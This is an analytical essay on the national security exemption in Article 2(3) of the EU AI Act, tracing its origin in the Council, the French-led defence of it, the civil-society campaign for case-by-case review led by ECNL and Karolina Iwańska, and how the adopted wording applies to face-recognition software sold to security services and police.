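# Karolina Iwańska on the national security exemption in the EU AI Act

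## How the Council came to exclude national security from the AI Act

The European Commission proposed the Artificial Intelligence Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where member state governments negotiate and adopt EU laws, passed it in 2024. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Commission had proposed excluding only military systems. Governments added national security in the Council and then defended the addition against Parliament. Critics call the result a blanket exemption, meaning that it applies automatically to a whole category of uses, without a case-by-case test of necessity.

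Karolina Iwańska, a lawyer, is one of those critics. She worked at the Panoptykon Foundation in Warsaw before joining the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL). An undated Mozilla Foundation profile, *Karolina Iwańska*, lists her as ECNL's Digital Civic Space Advisor. ECNL, a non-governmental organisation in The Hague, campaigns for laws that protect civic space, the conditions in which people can associate, assemble, speak and take part in public life.

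Iwańska co-wrote two analyses of the finished Act. Day, Iwańska and colleagues (2024) published *Packed with loopholes* in April, as joint work by ECNL, the Civil Liberties Union for Europe and the European Civic Forum. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues (2024) followed in August with *Towards an AI Act that serves people and society*, which ECNL wrote for the European AI & Society Fund. Instead of the exemption, she and her co-authors favour a case-by-case test, in which the Act applies and a state must justify each departure from it on national security grounds.

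### The parts of the Act in dispute

The Act grades uses of AI by risk. Article 5 lists the prohibited practices, including social scoring and systems that exploit a person's age, disability or poverty to distort their behaviour. High-risk systems are legal only if their developers and users meet duties on testing, documentation and oversight. Certain users must also carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 before using a high-risk system. Iwańska and colleagues explain that limited-risk systems carry only transparency duties and minimal-risk systems carry none.

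The AI Act places duties on providers, which develop a system or put it on the market, and on deployers, which use it. Iwańska and colleagues give the example of software that scores welfare claimants for risk. If a company sells it to several municipalities, the company is the provider and each municipality is a deployer. A city that builds its own has to meet both sets of duties. Similarly, when a security service buys surveillance software, the service is the deployer and its supplier is the provider, so an exemption based on the software's purpose exempts both.

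Much therefore depends on how one classifies the purpose. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), a draft dated 29 November, defined law enforcement as the prevention, investigation, detection and prosecution of crime, including protection against threats to public security. Police work of this kind remains subject to the Act, with law enforcement exceptions that loosen particular rules. For instance, the draft let police use live face recognition in public to prevent a terrorist attack, but a judge or an independent authority had to authorise each use, normally beforehand. The draft left military systems to public international law, as the better framework for the use of lethal force.

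The term "national security" had no definition. Luca Bertuzzi, who covered the negotiations for the news site Euractiv, said in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Europe Advances Its AI Act*, that governments decide what it means. In counter-terrorism, an agency looking for a suspected bomber could plausibly describe the search as police work, which requires the authorisation, or as national security, which puts the search outside the Act. ECNL argued in *EU AI Act needs clear safeguards for AI systems* (2022) that developers face the same difficulty, because a company cannot know in advance whether its product will be used to investigate organised drug crime or a bomb threat.

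### Three words from Slovenia

The Commission's one-sentence version of Article 2(3) excluded AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes" from the Act and did not mention national security.

The government that holds the Council's rotating presidency chairs the meetings and drafts the compromises. Slovenia took over in July 2021. According to its progress report of 22 November, which the Council of the EU issued under the same title as the draft, a working party on telecommunications went through the proposal with the Commission. Interior and justice ministers discussed it at an informal meeting in July, and experts from both fields met again on 30 September to examine what it would mean for policing and the courts. In October the Presidency asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 replied.

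These comments and meetings led to the draft of 29 November, under which the Act would not apply to systems "developed or used exclusively for military or national security purposes". The one reason Slovenia gave for adding national security was that, under Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, it "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State". The progress report cites the wrong treaty, an error corrected in the draft a week later. Neither paper identifies the governments that had asked for the change, so they don't show that the idea came from France or any other government.

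Slovenia presented the change as a clarification, and much of the later dispute is about whether it was one. If the Treaty already puts everything connected with national security outside EU law, the three words change nothing. But one can also read the Treaty as settling only who is responsible for national security, which leaves the EU free to regulate products that security agencies buy. On that reading, the Slovenian draft removed something the Commission's text would have covered.

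### The 2022 position and the French intervention

Another year of drafting made the clause considerably wider. The Council unanimously adopted its negotiating position, or general approach, on 6 December 2022. In its announcement, reproduced on the European Commission's *Council of EU* page, the Council mentioned only an "explicit reference" to the exclusion of national security, defence and military purposes, but the new clause also dropped the word "exclusively". The exclusion now covered systems "if and insofar" as anyone marketed or used them for such activities, with or without modification, and "regardless of the type of entity" involved, which brought in private contractors. A second paragraph extended it to systems running outside the EU whose output served the same purposes inside it. The governments also wrote that the Act would not apply to activities outside the scope of EU law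 "and in any event" to military, defence or national security activities, so the exclusion no longer depended on whether the activity fell outside EU law.

What individual governments said in the Council's negotiations stayed private until January 2025. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) presented the findings of Investigate Europe, a cross-border team of journalists. The team drew on more than 100 documents from meetings of Coreper, the committee of member state ambassadors that prepares the Council's decisions, and spoke to people who had been present. According to the minutes, France's representative told the meeting of 18 November 2022: "The exclusion of security and defence … must be maintained at all costs." Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported the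 French position at a later meeting, which the article does not date. An anonymous source in Parliament who had taken part in the negotiations called the battle "one of the toughest and we lost it". The French government had not responded to the reporters by the time of publication.

This is valuable evidence, but it supports a narrower claim than the headline makes. The key word in the French statement is "maintained". The national security exemption had already been in the draft for a year, and Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations* reported the Council's position, including the exemption, as settled that same day. The minutes therefore show France defending an existing clause, but they don't show who thought of it. The journalists' reading of the remark is also rather imprecise. They take it to concern a provision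 under which only the military could conduct surveillance in public spaces, but the Commission's Article 2(3) dealt with the scope of the whole Act and did not mention surveillance.

The evidence also has more ordinary limits. Minutes are one note-taker's version of a discussion, and readers see only the lines that reporters chose to quote, in one case with a gap in the middle. The article quotes none of the eight supporting states. The official public record is little help in checking the account, at least in the form that the Council of the EU (2023) published for an ambassadors' meeting in November 2023. That record gives agenda items, document numbers and a line on the outcome, but not who argued what. The Parliament source spoke anonymously and was explaining a defeat.

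Much of the article is about the law enforcement exceptions. It reports that Spain defended predictive policing, Greece wanted prisons and border zones spared from a ban, and France pushed for a longer list of crimes that would justify live face recognition. These positions give some sense of the mood among governments, but they are not evidence about Article 2(3).

People writing at the time support the investigation's main point, and it seems well established that France was the most forceful advocate of the exemption. Bertuzzi named France as the typical example of a country that did not want its hands tied. *Landmark AI Deal*, published by the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), described governments "led by France" insisting on a broad exemption, although it referred to military and defence uses. All 27 governments voted for the general approach, so it would be wrong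 to conclude that nine imposed their will on the other eighteen. Iwańska does not appear in the Investigate Europe article, and its account of France is the journalists' own.

### What the governments wanted to protect

The constitutional argument is serious. The EU has only the powers that its treaties confer, and the Commission had based the Act on the treaty articles for the internal market and data protection. Internal market rules are an odd way to regulate how intelligence services look for spies, and a government that reads Article 4(2) literally will say that the EU has no power to do so. Spain, which held the Council presidency in the second half of 2023, was also concerned about legal certainty. In a note of 24 November, it told ambassadors at the Council of the EU that it was "imperative to spell out this exception", since doubts might persist about what the concept covered.

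Governments also have operational reasons, but the official papers discuss these almost only in relation to the police, rather than intelligence services. The same Spanish note defended nearly all the law enforcement exceptions by saying that police "must be able to continue to use artificial intelligence in their vital work". It kept sensitive operational data out of the reporting duties, let police skip the usual conformity assessment in urgent cases, and moved their entries in the EU register of high-risk systems to a secure, non-public database. The same reasoning could easily extend to a security service, since a file in a regulator's office, or an inspector with a right to read it, could reveal what the service is able to do, but this is an inference. The Slovenian and Spanish presidencies justified the national security clause itself on grounds of competence and legal clarity.

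France made the most concrete operational argument of any single government in a paper of the same date, which Maggiore and colleagues quote. It wanted to keep the ability to search for a person by visible signs of religious belief or political opinion, such as a badge, where that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The paper addressed a proposed ban on sorting people by biometric traits, which is a dispute about Article 5, but it at least shows the sort of capability that a government feared losing.

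The Treaty alone might not have been enough to protect these interests. Bertuzzi thought the exemption was much broader than the treaties' notion of national security, and Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, told the Investigate Europe team that rulings of the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, require states to justify such exceptions. If they are right, the governments were asking for more than Article 4(2) gives them, which would help explain why they wanted the exemption written into the Act. Bertuzzi also argued that national courts could apply an exemption in the Act, whereas relying on the Treaty would require the Court of Justice. This argument is less persuasive, because the Court of Justice has the final word on EU regulations as well as on the treaties.

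### Parliament's refusal and the trilogue of December 2023

Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023, by 499 votes to 28 with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* file. The Council's side-by-side table of the negotiating texts shows no Parliament amendment to Article 2(3), which by implication left the Commission's military-only wording in place. *EP's Amendments to the AI Act* (Pingen, 2023) records that members did change the list of prohibited practices, adding a ban on all live biometric identification in public spaces and restricting the use of such systems on recorded footage to the prosecution of serious crimes, with a judge's permission. These added prohibitions meant that governments stood to gain more from an exemption.

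Parliament, the Council and the Commission settled their differences in closed negotiations called trilogues. The talks of 2 and 3 October 2023 ended without agreement on scope, a few days after Amnesty International (2023) had published an open letter against a blanket exemption. In a note of 17 October to the Council of the EU, Spain then suggested two options with softer language. The first was a clause leaving the Act "without prejudice" to the member states' responsibility for defence and national security, "in line with EU law". The second was to keep the Council's firm exclusion for defence but borrow more flexible wording on national security from the Data Act, another recent EU law, and refer to the relevant court rulings in the preamble.

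By 24 November the Spanish Presidency had concluded that Parliament "appears to have no flexibility to accept the wording" of the general approach, and it proposed to split the clause. Military and defence systems would remain outside the Act. For national security, the Act would merely "not affect the competences of the Member States". This wording left room to ask whether a particular use really fell within those competences, whereas a full exclusion would have applied to any system classed as national security. As a concession to governments, the draft also protected their competences over "public security". But the Council's own definition of law enforcement included protection against threats to public security, so the new phrase risked blurring the line between national security and ordinary policing.

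The final trilogue opened on the afternoon of 6 December. Negotiators spent the first 22 hours largely on general-purpose AI models, where Parliament did well, and turned to prohibited practices and national security on Friday 8 December. They reached a deal shortly before midnight. In the headline of its report on that day, Agence Europe described a victory for the Council on security issues.

The deal as announced still resembled the Spanish split. According to the summary in eucrim's *Spotlight AI Act*, the Act would not affect member states' competences in national security and would not apply to systems used exclusively for military or defence purposes. The adopted Article 2(3) again excludes national security outright, alongside military and defence purposes. Perhaps the negotiators had already agreed to that on the Friday night and the summary was imprecise. Bertuzzi spoke of a "broad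 exemption" for national security the following day, but he also told Hendrix that some articles had no agreed text yet and that the coming weeks of technical drafting could still change matters of political substance.

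## The case for judging national security exceptions one by one

The campaign against the exclusion began within months of the Slovenian draft. In March 2022 ECNL published amendments to Article 2, which seven other organisations endorsed: European Digital Rights (EDRi), Access Now, AlgorithmWatch, ARTICLE 19, Electronic Frontier Finland, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and Iwańska's former employer, the Panoptykon Foundation. Over the next 20 months ECNL added a commissioned legal opinion, an opinion poll and several public letters. These documents are credited to organisations or to people other than Iwańska.

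### The amendment of March 2022

ECNL said it aimed to remove "national security purposes" from the exclusions, but its proposed wording still left room for exemptions. ECNL's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022) kept an exclusion for the military and narrowed it to operations under the EU's common foreign and security policy. It also proposed a new sentence saying that "any exemptions" for systems that member states use exclusively for national security would be "without prejudice to the application of Union law". In its explanation, ECNL asked that every such exemption pass a test of strict necessity and proportionality. The proposed article doesn't include such a test or say who would apply one, at what stage, or with what access to secret material, so in effect ECNL was leaving the courts to supply the test.

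ECNL's main argument was that the AI Act regulates products. It sets minimum rules for those on the EU market, mostly that a system should be accurate, robust and secure and perform as specified. Requiring a government to buy software that works does not stop it from deciding its own security policy. Exempting one group of customers, ECNL argued, would fragment the market and allow unreliable systems into the settings where mistakes are most serious.

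The other arguments were about abuse. ECNL's standard example was Pegasus, spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group nominally made for national security. Governments also used it for law enforcement, and some used it against ministers, journalists and dissidents. This is good evidence that governments stretch the label "national security" and that products sold for one purpose get used for others. It is weaker evidence about the AI Act, because ECNL did not show that Pegasus would count as an AI system or that any of the Act's duties would have stopped its misuse.

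ECNL also feared that states could "resuscitate" or "recycle" prohibited practices under a security label. Its example was live face recognition to prevent a terrorist attack, which is an odd choice because the draft already let police do that with authorisation. In that case, the exclusion would remove the need for a judge's approval. Social scoring would have been a better example, because the ban on it had no counter-terrorism exception.

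The claim that developers cannot tell security uses from police uses has a similar problem. ECNL concluded that nobody can define in advance a technology made exclusively for national security. But under the Slovenian wording, a product that suited both a drug investigation and a bomb threat would not have been "exclusively" for national security, so the Act would still have covered it. The argument became much stronger in December 2022, when the Council dropped that word and made the exclusion depend on each use. ECNL had better support for its claim that security and police work overlap. It quoted a 2014 opinion in which the Article 29 Working Party, then the joint body of Europe's data protection authorities, found the work of intelligence services "more than ever before intertwined" with that of the police.

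### Korff's reading of the Court of Justice

None of this answered the governments' constitutional argument that Article 4(2) of the Treaty leaves national security to the member states. To answer it, ECNL turned to Douwe Korff, emeritus professor of international law at London Metropolitan University. In *Opinion on the implications of the exclusion from new binding European instruments*, Korff (2022) relied chiefly on two judgments of the Court of Justice.

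The Court decided *La Quadrature du Net* on 6 October 2020. The case concerned French and Belgian laws that required phone and internet companies to keep records for a year of whom all their customers had contacted, when and from where. Nine governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply to such laws because their purpose was national security. They included France, as well as Hungary, Sweden and the Czech Republic, which later sided with France in the Council.

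The Court of Justice (CJEU) said in paragraph 135 that national security covers the prevention and punishment of activities that could seriously destabilise a country's basic constitutional, political, economic or social structures, such as terrorism. In paragraph 136, it distinguished threats of this gravity from the general risk of disturbances to public security, even serious ones. A government would therefore struggle to convince the Court that a climate protest or an ordinary drug gang is a matter of national security. Counter-terrorism clearly qualifies, but the police and the intelligence services often do the same work in that area.

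In paragraph 99, the passage campaigners quote most, the CJEU held that the "mere fact" that a state acts to protect national security does not make EU law inapplicable. It reasoned that the French and Belgian laws imposed duties on private companies, and EU law regulates how those companies handle customer data. When a state intercepts communications itself, without imposing duties on companies, the EU's electronic privacy rules do not apply. National law and the European Convention on Human Rights then govern the interception, and EU data protection law for the police may also apply.

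The Court decided that EU law applied but did not forbid the surveillance altogether. The CJEU's *PRESS RELEASE No 123/20* (2020) reports that states may not order blanket retention of everyone's records, even for national security, unless they face a serious threat. The threat must be genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must have a time limit, though the state can renew it, and a court or an independent body must be able to review the order and give a binding decision. This was the campaign's clearest model of a case-by-case test, and it still allows a government to keep records on an entire population. Such a test may restrict a security service very little, but it requires the service to justify itself to an outside body.

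Korff also relied on the passenger records judgment of 21 June 2022 (case C-817/19). It concerned a directive under which airlines hand over passengers' details so that national authorities can screen them for links to terrorism and serious crime. Korff read the judgment as making clear that opaque AI systems violate the essence of the right to an effective remedy under the Charter, the EU's bill of rights. If nobody can explain why the software flagged a traveller, neither the traveller nor a judge can contest the result. Korff concluded that the AI Act should prohibit unexplainable systems in any decision that significantly affects a person's rights. That is a broad conclusion to draw from a ruling on one directive, and such a rule would have prohibited many ordinary uses of machine learning. For the exemption itself, the judgment is more useful for understanding what the Charter requires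 of a screening system than for determining where the Charter stops applying.

Korff drew two conclusions about national security from these rulings. In Conclusion 5, he accepts that the Treaty keeps national security matters outside the EU's powers, but adds that states may not use their own powers in a way that undermines EU rules in neighbouring areas, such as data protection or the internal market. When a state, for security reasons, imposes duties on a body whose work EU law governs, those duties must respect the Charter, and the Court of Justice can check that they do. These bodies include phone companies and, according to Korff, national police forces and Europol, the EU's police agency.

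Conclusion 6 applies this to the exchange of data. Security agencies receive information from private firms, Europol and the EU border agency Frontex, and pass information back. Korff wanted the rules on these exchanges, including the AI Act, to be tight enough that nobody could avoid the Act by routing work through an exempt agency.

ECNL summarised the opinion more boldly, writing that there "cannot be a blanket national security exemption" because any exemption must be proportionate, and warning of "a largely digital rights-free zone". Korff's two conclusions don't quite establish that a blanket exemption is impossible. In *La Quadrature du Net*, governments were trying to avoid an EU law already in force, whereas in 2022 the EU's own legislators were deciding how far a new law should reach. The CJEU had pointed out that an older data protection directive excluded security work "regardless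 of the person carrying out those operations", and that such broad wording could cover private companies. The Council's December 2022 phrase, "regardless of the type of entity", has much the same effect.

The resemblance may be deliberate. Vogiatzoglou (2024), in *The AI Act National Security Exception*, traces almost identical wording to the position governments took in 2021 on a separate privacy law, the proposed ePrivacy Regulation, and describes it as their response to the ruling. She thinks the exemption arguably conflicts with the Court's case law, which in her view overrides the AI Act. She may be right if paragraph 99 expresses a limit that comes from the Treaty itself. But the Court's remarks about the older directive suggest otherwise, and settling the matter would take a new judgment.

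### What deleting the words would have changed

If Parliament had won and the Act had never mentioned national security, the outcome would probably have been the same for a security service that built and ran its own system. Korff accepts that the EU cannot legislate for such an agency's own activities, so the service would have remained under national law and the European Convention.

Dropping the exclusion would have affected companies that supply intelligence services. ECNL's point about the market is a better argument here than Conclusion 5, because a company that sells face recognition to an intelligence service does so by choice, not under orders from the state. The sale is a commercial transaction of the kind that the Act regulates. Without the exclusion, the provider of a high-risk system would have had to test and document it whoever the customer was. Most of the bans in Article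 5 cover selling as well as using, so nobody could lawfully have sold a security service a system for social scoring.

Even so, the gain would have been uneven. Whether a system is high-risk depends largely on a list of areas that includes law enforcement but has no entry for intelligence work. The ban on live face recognition in the Commission's draft also covered only law enforcement. ECNL cited an argument by Nathalie Smuha and other legal scholars that an intelligence agency may count as a law enforcement authority when it protects the public against security threats. If that argument is wrong, the Act would have applied to many intelligence tools but imposed few requirements on them.

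The case law helps most with contractors that run systems on an agency's behalf. Vogiatzoglou reads *La Quadrature du Net* as confining the national security exception to purely governmental activity, with no private actor involved. On that reading, when an agency hires a company to analyse its data, EU law applies to at least the company's part of the work. This could affect many systems because, as she notes, security agencies may lack the money and skills to develop AI without the industry's help.

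If a security service runs an untested system and passes the resulting list of suspects to a police force, the force is arguably neither a provider nor a deployer, because it only receives the list. Conclusion 6 identifies this gap, but closing it would have needed a specific rule on such exchanges, which ECNL's amendment did not contain. Data protection law already fills part of the gap. According to Vogiatzoglou, it applies where the personal data came from a private company or a police force, even if the AI Act does not, and the Charter then applies too.

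So deleting the exemption would mainly have shifted the burden of argument to governments. To keep a supplier or contractor out of the Act, a government would have had to invoke the Treaty and, if someone objected, persuade a court. I think that matters, but it is a narrower point than the claim that a few words decided whether Europe would have a rights-free zone.

The campaign also offered little to governments that worried about secrecy. Korff wanted independent experts to audit AI systems continuously, with the results, the underlying data and the algorithms open to outside scientific review. He rejected "national security" as a reason to withhold them. An intelligence service would be very unlikely to agree to this. The Court's 2020 requirement of review by a judge or an independent body with binding powers would have been much easier to defend in the Council.

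### The poll

ECNL also tried to show that the public agreed with it. It commissioned the research company Focaldata to survey 6,105 people in 12 EU countries, about 500 in each, in late September 2022. According to ECNL's *Public opinion polling among EU citizens*, 70% agreed that governments using AI for national security should always ensure respect for the rights of all individuals and groups. Some 55% were concerned about AI in national security and defence, and 65% would be concerned if another EU country they were visiting offered weaker protection against the use of AI by secret services.

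The 70% comes from a choice between two statements, which ECNL (2022) published with the full results. Another 19.1% chose the alternative, that a government "shouldn't always have to" ensure that everyone's rights are respected, and 10.9% didn't know. Few people like to say that rights are optional, and the question included no reason why a government might want an exception. None of the published questions mentions the AI Act or covers whether the EU, rather than national parliaments, should set the rules. In *New poll exposes public fears over the use of AI by governments*, Skoric and Nichols (2022), both on ECNL's staff, went beyond the data when they reported that 70% wanted rights respected "without any exceptions", words that were not in the question. The phrase also seems inconsistent with a campaign that accepted exceptions and wanted to test them one at a time.

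The 55% means less than it seems to, because people were about equally uneasy about banking and credit scoring (56%) and the tracking of social media and internet use (54%). Respondents also answered a more concrete question about how they would feel if their government, "including secret services", used face recognition in places such as city squares and shopping malls. Of them, 49% were uncomfortable and 44% comfortable. Answers differed widely by country, with 74% of Poles uncomfortable and 51% of Belgians comfortable. The pooled figures are averages of 12 equal national samples, so Ireland counts for as much as Germany.

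A survey by IE University in Spain gives a different impression. Biometric Update reported that it found 75% of Europeans support the use of AI by the police and the military. The two results are compatible, since people can want security services to have AI and also to respect people's rights. Neither poll shows what Europeans think of the exemption.

### The letters of 2023

After the Council had fixed its position, campaigners tried to reopen it before the negotiations with Parliament reached national security. On 8 August 2023 the Viennese digital rights group epicenter.works (2023) and ECNL wrote to Florian Tursky, the Austrian state secretary responsible, asking Austria to start a discussion in the Council. They said they knew of no government that opposed human rights safeguards for security AI in principle. They understood that the Council had acted out of concern about the limits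 of EU powers, a point they called "legally disputed", citing Korff's opinion. They also quoted the UN Special Rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, who had called for the exclusion to be removed and warned of "a terrible precedent regionally and globally".

Later that month ECNL's *Potential loopholes in new European legislation* (2023) introduced a joint blog post by Francesca Fanucci of ECNL and Catherine Connolly of the campaign Stop Killer Robots. They opposed blanket exemptions for both military and national security systems, and wanted risk and impact assessments before deployment and throughout use. Their proposal at least partly explained what a case-by-case test would involve. It also went well beyond ECNL's 2022 amendment, which had left much of the military outside the Act.

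The largest joint effort was the open letter of September 2023, *The AI Act Must Protect the Rule of Law*, which Amnesty International also published. ECNL drafted and coordinated it with the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Civic Forum. According to Statewatch, one of the signatories, more than 60 organisations backed the letter. They included human rights groups from Hungary and Poland and international bodies such as the International Commission of Jurists. One of the letter's three demands concerned national security. The others were fundamental rights impact assessments for all high-risk systems and the removal of a clause that let providers decide for themselves that a system was not high-risk.

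The signatories conceded that national security can sometimes be a legitimate reason to restrict rights. They wanted any exception from the Act assessed "on a case-by-case basis", in line with the Charter and the case law of the Court of Justice. Their reasons were that the danger to rights is arguably greatest in security work, that national security has no commonly accepted definition, and that governments in countries where the rule of law is already weak could exploit a loophole. They again used Pegasus as the example, this time for its use inside the EU.

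The complaint about the definition needs some qualification, since ECNL had itself credited the Court with providing one in 2020. Europe lacked a definition that national agencies shared and applied before a case reached the Court in Luxembourg. The letter also asked for more than Korff's opinion could support. It said the Act's basic safeguards should be "equally respected" when anyone develops or uses AI for national security, with no exception for agencies acting alone. It specifically asked legislators to reject the Council's amendment. Rejecting it would have restored the Commission's text, which had no case-by-case test either.

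Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, wrote to the three EU institutions on 8 November 2023, a month before the final trilogue. In an annex to the letter, Türk (2023), in *UNITED NATIONS*, criticised the Council's "blanket exemption" for national security and the exceptions for law enforcement and border control. His office argued that AI is already widely used in these fields and that there is evidence it disproportionately targets people in marginalised communities. The office said intrusive tools in such settings call for "enhanced safeguards and due process guarantees, not less". The argument rests on international human rights law, which binds every member state whatever the AI Act covers. Türk did not discuss Article 4(2), on which the Council had based the exclusion.

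## What Article 2(3) says and why Iwańska calls the result a rights-free zone

The Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to European Sources Online. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended much of the Act in July 2026, changed the paragraphs near Article 2(3) on product safety and data protection but not Article 2(3) itself. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows no change to it. Article 2(3) has a clause on the competences of member states, the exclusion itself, and a clause on systems that run outside the EU. Recital 24, in the preamble, gives the reasons for the exclusion and deals with systems that serve several purposes. A recital can guide a court's reading of an article but can't override it.

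### The wording, clause by clause

Under the opening clause, the Act does not apply outside the scope of EU law and must not "in any event" affect the member states' competences over national security. This is close to the softer wording that Spain proposed in November 2023 as a substitute for a full exclusion. The adopted text contains both this clause and a full exclusion, but it omits the protection in Spain's draft for member states' competences over "public security". The European Parliament and the Council kept the prevention of threats to public security in the definition of law enforcement, which the Act regulates.

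The exclusion covers AI systems "where and in so far" as someone sells them, puts them into service or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because the exclusion depends on what people do with a system, the Act can apply to the same software in one office but not in another.

Article 2(3) again includes the word "exclusively", which the Council had dropped in 2022. Recital 24 still opens with the Council's older formula, without the word, which looks like a leftover from the earlier draft. The word restricts companies, because a product marketed to both security services and police forces doesn't qualify for the exemption. It restricts intelligence services much less because, according to the recital, the Act doesn't cover a service's use of a police product for national security.

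A harder case is a single use with two purposes, such as a joint search by police and an intelligence service for a suspected bomber. On a literal reading, the search is not exclusively for national security because it also serves a criminal investigation, so the Act should apply. The recital doesn't address this case. A government would probably argue that each body's part in the search has its own purpose.

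The phrase "with or without modification" means an agency can adapt a commercial product and stay exempt. The agency could retrain the software on its own watchlist or switch off the logs that record each search. Elsewhere in the Act, a deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties.

The phrase "regardless of the type of entity" extends the exemption to private contractors. It appears in all three clauses, but only the competence clause limits it to bodies that a member state has "entrusted" with security tasks. Under a literal reading of the other two, a port operator that decided by itself to scan dockers' faces for foreign agents could claim a national security purpose. A court would probably reject that claim because the Treaty reserves national security to states.

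The last clause of Article 2(3) exempts foreign AI systems whose output is used in the EU exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally covers providers and deployers outside the EU if their system's output is used in the EU. According to Recital 22, this rule prevents circumvention, for example by a European firm that sends its data abroad and gets back only the results. Under the exemption, an intelligence service can send photographs to a company outside the EU and receive a list of names without the Act applying to either of them.

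None of these clauses defines national security. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reports that the Commission defined it in guidelines of 4 February 2025, and eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* adds that the Commission wants the exclusions read narrowly. This helps the critics somewhat, but the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) are not binding and leave the final interpretation to the Court of Justice.

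### One product and three uses

Under Recital 24, if someone uses an exempt system for another purpose, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use and the user must make sure the system complies. The recital also requires a company that sells a system for both security and other purposes to make it comply before the sale. A security agency that buys the system may still use it outside the Act.

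A company might develop software that compares faces on camera footage with a database of photographs, and sell it only to an intelligence service. The Act would then impose no duties on the company as a provider or on the service as a deployer, so any restrictions would have to come from other law. The company would not have to test the software to the Act's standards, document how it works or put it through a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The service could run the software on live cameras in a city square without a fundamental rights impact assessment and without the authorisation that the Act requires the police to obtain. It could also fill the database using tools that collect faces indiscriminately from the internet, which Article 5 forbids to everyone the Act covers.

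Now the service lends the software to police investigating a robbery. The Act applies, and systems that identify people at a distance are high-risk. What the police must do depends on the kind of search:

- **Identifying an unknown robber from a shop's recording.** Article 26 requires no authorisation for a first identification based on facts linked to the crime. The police still need trained staff to oversee the system, must keep its logs, and must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment.
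- **Searching recorded footage for a known suspect.** The same duties apply, and the police must also ask a judge or another authority with binding powers for authorisation, at the latest within 48 hours.
- **Searching live cameras in public places.** Article 5 bans this unless the suspected offence is on a list in Annex II and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years. Armed or organised robbery is on the list, but an unarmed thief acting alone would not normally qualify. The police need prior authorisation, or must request it within 24 hours in an emergency. They must also complete an impact assessment and register the system, though registration can follow later if the case is urgent. If the judge refuses, they must stop at once and delete the results.

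The police would also have a practical problem, because nobody has tested the software for compliance. Recital 24 makes the user responsible for compliance, but the user may have no access to the training data or the technical documents. Under the amended Article 25, when a system gets a new provider, the original company must give that provider documentation and technical access. It is doubtful whether this binds a company whose original sale was exempt, so a careful police force would buy a different product.

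The ban on live searches, with its exceptions, has applied since 2 February 2025, but the 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems that search recorded footage to 2 December 2027. Systems intended for public authorities and already on the market by then have until 2 August 2030. So in December 2026, police who search recorded footage have few more duties under the Act than an intelligence service doing the same, and the exemption matters mainly for the prohibited practices.

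Finally, the company decides to sell the software to both customers. It now has all the duties of a provider, including risk management, checks on the training data, technical documentation and a conformity assessment. The police have the duties already described. The intelligence service gets a product that has passed the Act's tests, but still needs no impact assessment or authorisation to use it. For products like this one, the adopted text provides much of what ECNL called for in 2022 in its argument about unreliable products. The text is weaker on software that a company sells only to security services.

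The amount of exempt software will depend partly on money. Vogiatzoglou doubts that developing AI solely for national security, just to avoid the Act, would be profitable. She also thinks companies that sell to both national security and other customers will have to build at least two versions, one compliant and one not. This seems wrong, as recital 24 allows a company to sell one compliant version to everyone. Some companies may still prefer two. The Act defines a system's intended purpose by what the provider writes in its instructions, sales material and technical documents, so a company could try to sell almost identical software under two descriptions.

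### The charge in *Packed with loopholes*

Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. Three weeks later, Iwańska published *Packed with loopholes* with Jonathan Day and Eva Simon of Liberties and Kerttu Willamo of the European Civic Forum. The national security exemption is the fourth of the five flaws they identify. In the heading, they call the use of AI for national security "a rights-free zone", but in the text they more cautiously write "a largely digital rights-free zone". ECNL had used the longer phrase in 2022, so Iwańska did not invent it for this paper.

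The four authors object that the exemption is automatic. A government could invoke national security to introduce a banned system, such as mass biometric surveillance, without any technical or fundamental rights safeguards, whether a public authority or a private company runs it. They expect this to encourage the "widespread use of poorly developed and inherently harmful systems", and they think the danger is greatest in countries where the rule of law has already weakened. As in the open letter of 2023, they ask for a case-by-case test instead.

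They are right about automatic exemption and private companies, as the wording of Article 2(3) shows. Mass biometric surveillance is a weaker example, because the Act has no general ban on it and the ban on live face recognition covers only law enforcement. The collection of faces from the internet would have been a better one. The prediction about poorly developed systems is plausible for software built only for security services, but much less so for products that companies also sell to the police.

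Day and colleagues also say that negotiators introduced the blanket exemption "at the last stages of opaque trilogue negotiations". This is mistaken as a history of the idea. The exclusion had been in the Council's drafts since November 2021, and Day and colleagues' own organisations had campaigned against it before the final talks. They may have meant only that the exemption entered the agreed text late, when Parliament gave way and a full exclusion replaced Spain's softer wording. But a reader unaware of the earlier drafts would picture a last-minute surprise, when in fact the campaigners had lost a long and fairly open dispute. The last stage also brought a small improvement on the Council's 2022 position, because the word "exclusively" returned.

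Their complaint about oversight is more persuasive. They say it is unclear how anyone could verify that a particular use of AI is justified, or how the people affected could challenge it. An exempt system needs no entry in the EU register and no impact assessment, so the Act gives outsiders no document to request. Someone who never learns that software flagged them is unlikely to complain. They go too far in suggesting that oversight may be "non-existent", because they don't compare national oversight bodies. They also link to a news report about a challenge to Polish surveillance at the European Court of Human Rights, which is one way to contest such measures. The court ruled against Poland the following month.

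### Whether the zone is free of rights

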